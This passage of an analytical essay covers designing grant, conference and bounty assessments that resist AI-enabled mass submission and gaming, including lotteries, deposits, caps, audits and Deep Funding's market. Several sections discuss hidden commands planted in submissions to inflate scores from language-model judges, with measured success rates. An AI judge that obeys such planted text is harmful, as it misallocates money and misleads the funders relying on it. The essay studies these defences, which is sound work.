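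If people can enter more than once, randomness lets them improve their odds by trying again. The applicant at 49 has a one-third chance on each try, and three independent tries raise the chance of succeeding at least once to about 70%. People can also gain by resubmitting the same document to a language model whose scores vary between runs. Randomness therefore works best where each person gets one entry.

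### Partial lotteries

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject proposals below a quality threshold, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Suppose 100 people apply for ten grants of £10,000. Under an ordinary ranking, moving from 11th place to 10th is worth £10,000. If 40 proposals pass the threshold in a partial lottery, passing it is worth a 25% chance of a grant, or £2,500 on average. A £3,000 rewrite that moves a proposal from just below the cutoff to just above it would therefore be worth the cost under the ranking but not under the lottery.

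The total incentive to polish falls by less than that comparison suggests, because many more applicants are close to the line. The last column of the table gives the average value, across all applicants, of raising one's own score by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Share of applicants in the draw | Chance of winning once in the draw | Winners' average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average value of a small boost |
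|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ordinary ranking) | 100% | 1.75 | £175 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.40 | £140 |
| 40% | 25% | 0.97 | £97 |
| 100% (pure lottery) | 10% | 0 | £0 |

The last two columns fall in exact proportion. Like other ways of giving the score less weight, a lottery therefore weakens selection by the same proportion as it weakens the incentive to polish. Winners' average quality falls by less than their average score, because scores are an imperfect measure of quality. If a score's correlation with quality is 0.49, as the UKRI data implied for a single reviewer, moving from the ranking to the 40% draw lowers the winners' average quality from 0.86 to 0.47 standard deviations above the mean. The funder recovers this loss only if people respond by polishing less. The loss is smallest where scores are already only weakly related to quality, which may become more common as AI makes every proposal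 read well.

The other argument for partial lotteries is that they could save applicants' time. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) used the economic theory of contests to compare the effort that goes into proposals with the value of the science that the grants produce. They found that the two can be similar when only a few proposals can win, and suggested partial lotteries as one way to reduce the waste. This argument is weaker if applicants now use £100 of software to do what used to take weeks.

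But a lottery can attract more entries. An applicant who expected to come 30th had almost no reason to enter the ranked competition, whereas a place in the draw is worth £2,500. If a passable proposal takes £500 of work, people will keep joining until about 200 passable entries share the ten grants, since each then has a 5% chance of winning, worth £500. If AI cuts the work to £50, the number rises to about 2,000. The reviewers have to read every entry, so a lottery can become too expensive to run even if it succeeds in getting applicants to spend less effort on polish.

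Mass submission is a particular danger in a partial lottery because every entry that passes screening has the same chance of winning. Suppose a lottery awards ten grants and 40 honest proposals pass. If somebody also submits 1,000 machine-written proposals and 10% of them pass, the honest proposals would win only about three grants. In a ranked competition, the machine-written proposals would have to beat the best honest ones to win as many grants. A partial lottery therefore needs both a low false-accept rate (the chance that a worthless entry passes) and a limit on how many entries each person can submit.

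Real lotteries have provided little evidence on gaming so far. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants and got 126 replies, a 39% response rate. Of those who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% favoured it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, so lotteries may not reduce applicants' effort as the theory predicts. However, proposals still had to pass a threshold, which gave applicants good reason to keep working on them, and the survey took place before applicants had chatbots to help them write.

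The British Academy began a trial of partial randomisation for its small research grants in 2022 and has reported that awards went to a more diverse group of researchers afterwards. The draw itself could have caused this, or new people could have decided to apply, and comparing rounds before and after the trial began can't easily separate the two. A funder could learn more by randomly assigning some calls to a lottery and others to a ranking, then comparing the number of entries, the hours spent on them and the share that reviewers judge worthless.

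### Keeping the criteria secret

In the Kenyan experiment, keeping the standard rule secret also reduced its error more than making the published rule robust did. People who knew that the app was meant to identify high earners, but not how, mostly guessed wrong. Across all the secret rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lowered people's pay. When people could see the formula, 75% were in the direction that raised it.

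That protection probably wouldn't last. The participants had little chance to learn the secret rules, because each applied only briefly and the team never gave anyone a secret challenge after showing them a published rule for the same characteristic. Lenders face more patient opponents. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn a secret rule through leaks or from its decisions, as spammers do with search rankings.

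Keeping a rule secret tends to discourage individual applicants more than professionals. Uncertainty about the rule deters people who dislike risk, because they might pay for a change that doesn't help. It deters someone who sends thousands of entries much less, because their failures and successes average out.

Keeping the rules secret is also unfair to applicants in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. Someone who doesn't know why they lost can't correct a mistake or challenge a bad rule, and European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy also seldom applies equally to everyone, since a former employee's friends or a well-connected consultant's clients may know what other applicants don't.

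A reasonable compromise is to publish what the assessor wants and withhold the details that help only with gaming. An applicant who learns that a funder values a realistic budget can write a better budget, whereas the exact wording of a screening model's prompt mainly helps applicants fool the model. The assessor should still choose a rule that would work tolerably if the details leaked. The Kenyan results suggest that this sacrifices little performance, since the robust rule did at least as well as the standard one even when the rules were secret.

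### Several AI judges

An assessor can also score each entry with several different language models, so that a trick that works on one of them is not enough. Suppose a hidden command works on each of three models 7% of the time, which is about the rate Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini on ICLR papers. If the models' failures are independent, the command works on a majority only 1.4% of the time. But if it works on each model 63% of the time, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it works on a majority 69% of the time, so voting is worse than using one model alone.

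Different models are unlikely to fail independently. They learn from much of the same text, and a screening system usually gives them all the same extracted words, including any that a person can't see. In Sandström and Thelwall's study of Swedish grant proposals, the models' scores had a higher average correlation with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores (0.22). If every pair of models were about that similar, averaging five of them would raise the correlation with the experts to 0.32, and adding more could not raise it above 0.38. The models also agree on something the experts didn't reward, and an applicant who discovers it can raise the whole panel's score at once.

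The way an assessor combines scores also affects how much an attacker can gain. Suppose three models each give a paper 5 out of 10, and hidden text raises one of those scores to 9. The average rises to 6.3, but the median stays at 5. Using the lowest score would force an attacker to fool all three models, but one unusually low score could then get an honest paper rejected.

Picking one judge at random for each entry is cheaper, and if a trick works on only one of three models, it cuts the trick's value by two-thirds. But the score could then depend more on which judge was picked than on the paper. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested gave high scores to most papers even without hidden text, while others gave them to very few. The assessor would have to compare each paper only with others scored by the same model.

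When several AI models judge the same entry, the gap between their scores may be more useful than the average. A trick that works on one model but not another produces a gap, so a person can review the entries with the largest gaps. Some of these will be honest but unusual work, so a large gap alone should not disqualify an entry. At least one model should judge from an image of the page to guard against hidden text.

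## Rules on entry, checking and payment

Even with a good scoring rule, an assessor will sometimes pay for a worthless entry, and somebody still has to read every entry. The assessor can also charge people to enter, check their claims, change who judges them, or hold back payment. Most of these measures burden honest entrants as well as cheats.

### Fees and deposits

A refundable *deposit* is money that an entrant hands over with an entry and loses if the assessor judges the entry worthless. Suppose that a worthless entry costs *c* to make and that the assessor wrongly pays for it with probability *f*, the false-accept rate. If it succeeds, the sender collects the payout *P* and gets the deposit *D* back. Otherwise the sender loses the deposit. The sender's average profit is

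***f* × *P* − *c* − (1 − *f*) × *D***

which is zero when

***D* = (*f* × *P* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *f*)**

If a worthless entry costs $1 to make, the break-even deposits are:

| False-accept rate | Deposit for a $500 payout | Deposit for a $50,000 payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None needed | $49 |
| 1% | $4 | $504 |
| 10% | $54 | $5,554 |

With a deposit above this level, worthless entries lose money on average and sending more of them increases the loss, so the assessor doesn't need to know who the senders are. Per-subscriber royalties work similarly, since a fake account can never earn back more than its own fee.

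Deposits are much less effective against someone who has found a way to fool the assessor. If invented evidence works one time in ten, the deposit for a $50,000 payout has to exceed about $5,500 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and few honest people would risk that much.

Honest applicants who lose also need their money back. If a funder with a 5% success rate returned deposits only to winners, an honest applicant would usually lose the $504 deposit. The funder could return it to everyone who sent a competent proposal, but then anyone whose worthless proposal looked competent would also get a refund. If half of the worthless proposals looked competent, the deposit would have to be about $1,000.

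A non-refundable fee avoids arguments over refunds, but honest entrants have to pay it too. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced one for 2026, and its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set the price at $100 per submission. IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* exempts a paper if none of its authors appears on any other submission. IJCAI uses the proceeds to give some of its reviewers cheaper registration.

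At a 1% false-accept rate, the $100 fee makes submitting a worthless paper unprofitable for anyone who values acceptance at less than about $10,000. The exemption protects a student with a single paper, unless a co-author has another one. A supervisor who co-authors ten students' papers makes all ten subject to the fee. Someone who invents a different author for each fake paper pays nothing, so the exemption works only if the conference checks identities.

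Fees can also help pay for checking, though perhaps not by much. A reader who commented on Brockmeier's article about curl suggested keeping the bounty but charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real bug. About one in 20 reports to curl was genuine in 2025, so twenty reports would bring in $200 and cost $20 in rewards. Checking them would take 30 hours at the team's lowest estimate of 1.5 hours each, so the remaining $180 would provide $6 an hour. The fee would be more useful for discouraging bad reports, but a $20 reward would hardly attract skilled researchers.

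### Caps on entries

Since late September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. NIH (2025) had evidence that AI tools let some investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap covers resubmissions and applications with several leaders, but not training and conference grants.

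If each worthless application had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sent 40 would have a 33% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 6% for someone who sent six. The cap is also easy to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. Under the same policy, NIH doesn't consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. That rule is harder to enforce, because NIH has to work out who wrote the text.

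However, the cap can't do much about a general rise in applications. NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators. If applications double because twice as many people apply, a limit of six per person changes almost nothing. The cap also affects some honest investigators who lead many joint projects or need to resubmit several proposals.

Funders more often limit how many applications each institution can send, according to Salmon. One UKRI programme allowed each organisation to lead only one application, and another set limits based on the number of research staff. Salmon quotes an official review warning that universities then have to do more of the selection themselves, and that they may be biased or less experienced at it. A university's internal contest can also eliminate a proposal before the funder sees it, and it gives applicants another score to game.

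### STOC's names and videos

The call for papers for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. It also requires authors to put their names on their papers, post them publicly and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's organisers were worried about authors who use AI to solve important problems without understanding the solution.

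STOC's two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, and that there might be many more without new rules. On 3 November 2026, just after the deadline, STOC's public list contained 1,665.

Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, so STOC grew more despite its rules. But STOC's deadline came later, when AI tools had improved further, and nobody knows how many papers it would have received without the rules. STOC's cap on papers per person could not have prevented the increase, because 333 people with five papers each could have accounted for every submission. Submissions to ICLR tripled to 60,000.

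The video requirement should do more to discourage people who don't understand their own papers. At least one author must appear on screen to present the paper, AI-generated presenters aren't allowed, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. An author who knows the proof can record the talk in an afternoon, but someone who copied it from a chatbot has to learn it first. The list of 1,665 papers came before the video deadline of 16 November, so the number remaining after the deadline would better show whether the rule works.

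Authors can still read out an AI-written explanation in a recorded video, where reviewers can't ask them questions. The videos would total about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That could hurt a good researcher who speaks badly or is working in a second language, although authors can ask for an exception.

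Publishing authors' names puts their reputations at stake, but it also lets reviewers favour famous people. The organisers accepted this partly because knowing the authors makes it easier to avoid conflicts of interest. Because the papers are also public, reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. The use of these models gives authors a reason to add hidden text, but anyone can download a paper and look for it.

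### Reputation requirements

STOC's rules work partly because researchers care about their reputations. A ban achieves little on a website where new accounts are free, as curl found. A good record works like a deposit, but is earned through past work. If an account's history will bring its owner another $5,000 of income, the risk of losing that income deters more than a $504 deposit.

A platform that accepts entries only from people with good records will receive little spam, but it also shuts out newcomers. It could let newcomers pay a deposit instead, or limit them to one entry awaiting judgment at a time. Someone with ten fake accounts could still have ten entries waiting under that limit, but not thousands. The platform also has to watch for people who buy old accounts, as spammers buy old websites.

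### Random audits

Entry rules limit the number of lies that reach an assessor. Audits can make each lie less profitable. Suppose that a lie wins someone the payout *P* unless an audit catches it, in which case the liar gets nothing and also pays a penalty *L*. If the assessor audits a randomly chosen share *a* of the winners, lying doesn't pay as long as

***a* ≥ *P* ÷ (*P* + *L*)**

| Payout | Audit rate needed, fixed $10,000 penalty | Audit rate needed, penalty of nine times the payout |
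|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 91% | 10% |

The assessor has to audit more winners as the payout grows if the penalty is fixed, but can keep the same audit rate if the penalty grows in proportion to the payout.

The assessor needs to audit only winners, because a lie that doesn't win earns nothing. With a $10,000 payout and a $10,000 penalty, auditing half of the winners is enough to make lying unprofitable on average, if audits find every lie. If ten people out of 1,000 win, that takes five audits. If audits find only half of the lies, the assessor has to audit twice as often, which here means auditing all ten winners.

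Very large penalties reduce the need for audits, but few people could pay $900,000, and auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn one in 100 of the honest winners they audit, a 10% audit rate would ruin one honest winner in 1,000. Cautious people might not apply. It is easier to ban cheats or withhold money the assessor hasn't yet paid out, though neither matters much to someone who plans to cheat once and leave.

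### Checking only the likely winner

An assessor who can't fine anyone can still make lying useless. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied an assessor with one prize to give. Every applicant wants the prize, and only that applicant knows how much good they would do with it. The assessor can learn the truth about any applicant, but each check costs money.

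The best rule in the model names one applicant as the default. If none of the others makes a high enough claim, the default gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the assessor checks the applicant whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and awards the prize if the claim is true. The other applicants can't win without a check, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. The default also gains nothing by exaggerating, because winning without a check depends only on what the others claim.

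Suppose a grant would produce between £0 and £100,000 of benefit, with every value equally likely, and a check costs £8,000. The funder should check the highest claim whenever someone other than the default applicant claims more than £40,000. At exactly £40,000, choosing the better of the two applicants would produce £58,000 on average, or £50,000 after paying for the check, which is the same as giving the grant to the default applicant unchecked. If checks cost £18,000, the threshold rises to £60,000.

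With two applicants and checks that cost £8,000 each, the funder can skip the check 40% of the time. With ten applicants, at least one will almost always claim more than £40,000, so the funder makes about one check per grant, which still costs far less than checking all ten.

This works only if applicants understand that false claims can't win. Many people who sent false reports to curl believed they were true. If 200 people sincerely make the highest possible claim, the funder may have to check one after another until a claim holds up. The rule therefore needs a deposit or a cap to prevent mass submissions. It can also seem unfair, because the default has an advantage over equally good applicants. If two applicants are otherwise alike, the one who costs more to check has the advantage in the model, which would give people a reason to make their claims hard to verify.

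Interviews, too, are worth saving for likely winners because they take so much expert time. If three experts spend half an hour with each applicant, interviewing 400 applicants takes 600 hours of their time, while interviewing 20 finalists takes 30. But an interview may not expose an applicant who invented the preliminary data and understands the subject well enough to answer questions fluently, so the funder would have to ask for the data as well.

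### Applicants who judge each other

In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications and a surge doesn't overload them as it could a fixed panel. If 100 people apply and each reviews eight applications, every application gets eight reviews. If a review takes two hours, each extra application also gives its sender 16 hours of work. That would discourage mass submission, unless people who use AI to write their applications also use it to write their reviews.

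Applicants may mark their rivals down. Suppose the funder has 20 grants, and an applicant would otherwise finish 21st. That applicant would get a grant if just one of the top 20 fell behind them, and has an 85% chance of being given at least one of those 20 among eight randomly assigned applications to score. A score of 2 out of 10 instead of 8 lowers a rival's average by 0.75 points, which could easily decide a close case. The applicant doesn't need to know who is ahead, because they can mark down all eight. Using the median score instead of the average would limit the damage, as it does with AI judges.

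The funder can remove the temptation to mark down rivals by dividing applicants into two groups, with ten grants for each. Each group reviews only the other group's applications, so reviewers never score anyone who is competing for the same grants.

Fixing each group's share of the grants in advance can exclude some of the best applicants. Suppose the funder splits 100 applicants at random into two equal groups and awards 10 grants in each. One group will usually contain more than half of the 20 best applicants, so on average between one and two of the 20 grants will go to people outside the top 20, even if every review is accurate. The funder can reduce this number by spreading applicants from each field evenly between the groups.

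Two friends in different groups could also agree to praise each other. Three groups can prevent this if the first reviews the second, the second reviews the third, and the third reviews the first, so that no two people review each other. Three friends, one in each group, could still agree to praise one another's applications around the circle. Random assignment after the deadline makes such deals hard to plan, because friends can't know whose applications they will get.

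Applicants who review each other's proposals may have no reason to do it carefully, even if they have no reason to cheat. A funder can reject applications from people who submit careless reviews, much as ICML did with reviewers who broke its ban on AI. It could also reward reviewers who agree with the others, but that might discourage them from defending unusual ideas. Applicants also have to show their plans to other researchers in their field, who may be direct competitors. UKRI calls trials of the method at two of its research councils promising, and it is working on the method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada.

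### Paying for results

Paying only for verified results makes a convincing promise worth much less. Suppose a funder pays 20% of a $50,000 grant at the start and the rest when the work is done. A worthless proposal that fools the reviewers then earns $10,000 instead of $50,000. If reviewers accept 1% of worthless proposals, the deposit needed to make submitting them unprofitable drops from $504 to $100. Withholding the other $40,000 is also a penalty that the funder can always enforce.

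But the recipient has to find $40,000 to do the work. A university may have it, while an independent researcher may need to borrow it, and a year's loan at 10% interest would cost $4,000. Funders can reduce this problem by paying in stages, so that each payment covers the costs of the next stage, though somebody then has to check the work each time.

Paying only for results makes honest failure hard to deal with. If a project has a 50% chance of success and the researcher gets nothing for failing, the final payment has to be $80,000 for the researcher to break even, on average, on $40,000 of work. The funder still pays $40,000 on average, but the researcher carries the risk, and many would choose safer projects. Payment on results therefore suits work that has a good chance of success and a result somebody can check, such as fixing a known bug, but is a poor fit for basic research. People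 can also game the measure of success, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught the answers to the test.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has paid for some work in advance and some afterwards. *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* describes a $123,800 round that gave 12 projects $83,800 in advance, an average of about $7,000 each. That left up to $40,000, about a third, for rewards after the work. Projects without savings could use the advance to start work, and no project could collect a later reward just by promising good work.

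### Competing models and a human jury

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned in September 2025 against letting an AI decide who gets funding. He said people would write text that bypasses the AI's rules and demands all the money, and put it "in as many places as they can", according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. A single model that controls a large fund is an attractive target because one successful attack could win the whole fund.

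Buterin prefers what he calls *info finance*. Anyone can enter a model, the models compete to predict what people would decide, and a human jury makes spot checks. If an attacker's hidden text causes one model to predict wrongly, that model's owner loses money, and someone with a better model can profit by betting against it.

Deep Funding is an attempt to use this idea to support the software that Ethereum depends on. The market version, which Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, propose, has four steps:

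1. The organisers draw up a list of software projects.
2. People and their AI models bet on the share of the money that a jury would give each project.
3. Human jurors judge some of the projects, and the bets pay out according to how close they were.
4. The organisers divide the money by the market's prices, except where a jury verdict overrides them.

An earlier version offered prizes for the best models, so builders had a reason to submit several and hope that one would win. In the market, they have to stake money on every prediction, which removes the advantage of submitting many.

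For some of the bets, traders don't know which projects the jury will check. All the money goes to bets on the checked projects. If the jury checks ten projects out of 100, the bets on each of those ten carry ten times as much money as they would if the jury checked all 100. A bad prediction therefore costs more when checks are rarer, as the audit formula requires. Yeung and colleagues also suggest that anyone who adds a project to the list should pay a deposit, which they would lose if the project didn't rank among the top 128.

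The first trial, in late 2025, covered 45 projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that jurors made about 700 comparisons and that traders staked more than $10,000 on the outcome. Of the ten model builders who received a subsidy to take part, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 into the market to keep trading possible and got about $38,000 back, so the predictions cost them around $6,000. The winning model from a parallel contest with 30 entries determined how the funds were divided.

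A larger round followed, with $350,000 for 98 projects. A project could profit by pushing up its own price if the extra funding were larger than its loss on the bet. The organisers argue that it can't profit, because it loses its bet when the jury disagrees, but that loss can be small. Suppose a project is due $35,000, and the jury would let it keep 80% and pass 20% to the software it builds on. If it buys tokens until the market price reaches 100%, it keeps another $7,000. It pays about 90 cents on average for tokens worth 80 cents, losing 10 cents on each. If 5,000 tokens are enough to move the price, the project loses $500 to gain $7,000. It would lose money overall only if it had to buy more than 70,000 tokens, which would cost about $63,000.

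Other traders could push the price back, but only if they are watching and have money to spend. When the organisers published their update, model builders had placed only about $1,500 of trades.

The jury has been an even bigger problem. Allan Niemerg, who built the second round's voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. If there is a right answer and jurors err independently, one juror would be right about 72% of the time and a majority of five about 87%. So each spot check needs several jurors, but only about 20 people finished the new app's full set of questions. Most of the best data came from sessions in which an organiser sat down with a juror.

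Jurors also exaggerated. When comparing two projects, the typical juror rated one five times as valuable as the other, while the ratio that best fitted everyone's answers was 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing software in it. After the organisers combined this with the other comparisons, Solidity received about 25% of all funding.

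The new app showed jurors AI-written summaries of each project and an AI's suggestion of which to prefer. Jurors liked the summaries, but these weaken the human check that Buterin wanted, because the AI wrote them partly from each project's own description. A project could try to influence the jury by planting claims or hidden commands in that description. The suggestions came from a model that Niemerg had instructed to follow an existing ranking at least 90% of the time. If jurors follow them, the jury partly tests whether the traders' models agree with another model. Neither Niemerg nor the organisers' update reports a test with planted text, so Deep Funding has not yet shown that it resists the attack Buterin described.

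Niemerg concludes that motivation limits the supply of jurors more than the app does, and recommends requiring someone from every project to judge other projects before their own can receive money. This form of distributed peer review would produce more judgments from people who know the software, but these judges would all be competing for the same $350,000, so the organisers would also need to divide them into separate groups.

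A few people also hold a lot of power. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, decides which jurors' judgments count, and the operators added their own project to the list of recipients. Nothing suggests that they acted dishonestly, but a market can't correct a biased jury, because traders who expect the bias will bet on it.

In contests between models, a model can match the published jury scores by fitting the known answers, without learning how jurors think. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* includes an entry that matched the scores almost perfectly. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, another contestant reported that a model did badly on new data because it had so few judgments to learn from. Organisers therefore need to rank models on judgments that no contestant has seen.

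Predictions can also help expose collusion in other funding systems. Gitcoin often divides money according to how many people donate to each project and how much they give, so a project can gain from fake donors. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in which 11 models predicted the results of a $1.5 million round. The best had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. If a project raises far more than the models predicted, the organisers have a reason to look for fake donors. But an honest project that suddenly becomes popular will also raise more than predicted, so the gap isn't proof of cheating.

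### How the designs compare

These ratings are judgements based on the arguments and evidence above, since nobody has tested all the designs against the same attacks.

| Design | Mass submission | Hidden text | Plausible falsehood | Collusion | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Strong if large enough | Weak | Weak | Weak | Honest people with little money |
| Cap on entries | Strong against heavy senders, weak against many new ones | None | None | Weak, since friends can lend their names | People with many good projects |
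| Reputation requirement | Strong if accounts are hard to replace | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Newcomers |
| Random audits with penalties | Weak | Strong, since software can find most of it | Moderate, depending on what auditors can verify | Moderate | People whom auditors wrongly accuse |
| Checking the likely winner | Weak without an entry rule | Strong | Strong if the claim is checkable | Weak if the checker takes part | Good applicants who aren't the default |
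| Interview or video | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, since it tests understanding better than honesty | Weak | People who present badly |
| Distributed peer review in separate groups | Moderate | Weak if reviewers rely on AI | Weak | Moderate | Applicants, in time and exposed ideas |
| Payment after results | Strong | Strong | Strong if the result is checkable | Weak if the checker takes part | People without capital, and risky projects |
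| Competing models with a human jury | Strong if every prediction needs a stake | Moderate in theory, untested | Moderate | Weak in a small market or with a small jury | Jurors, and projects too new to judge |
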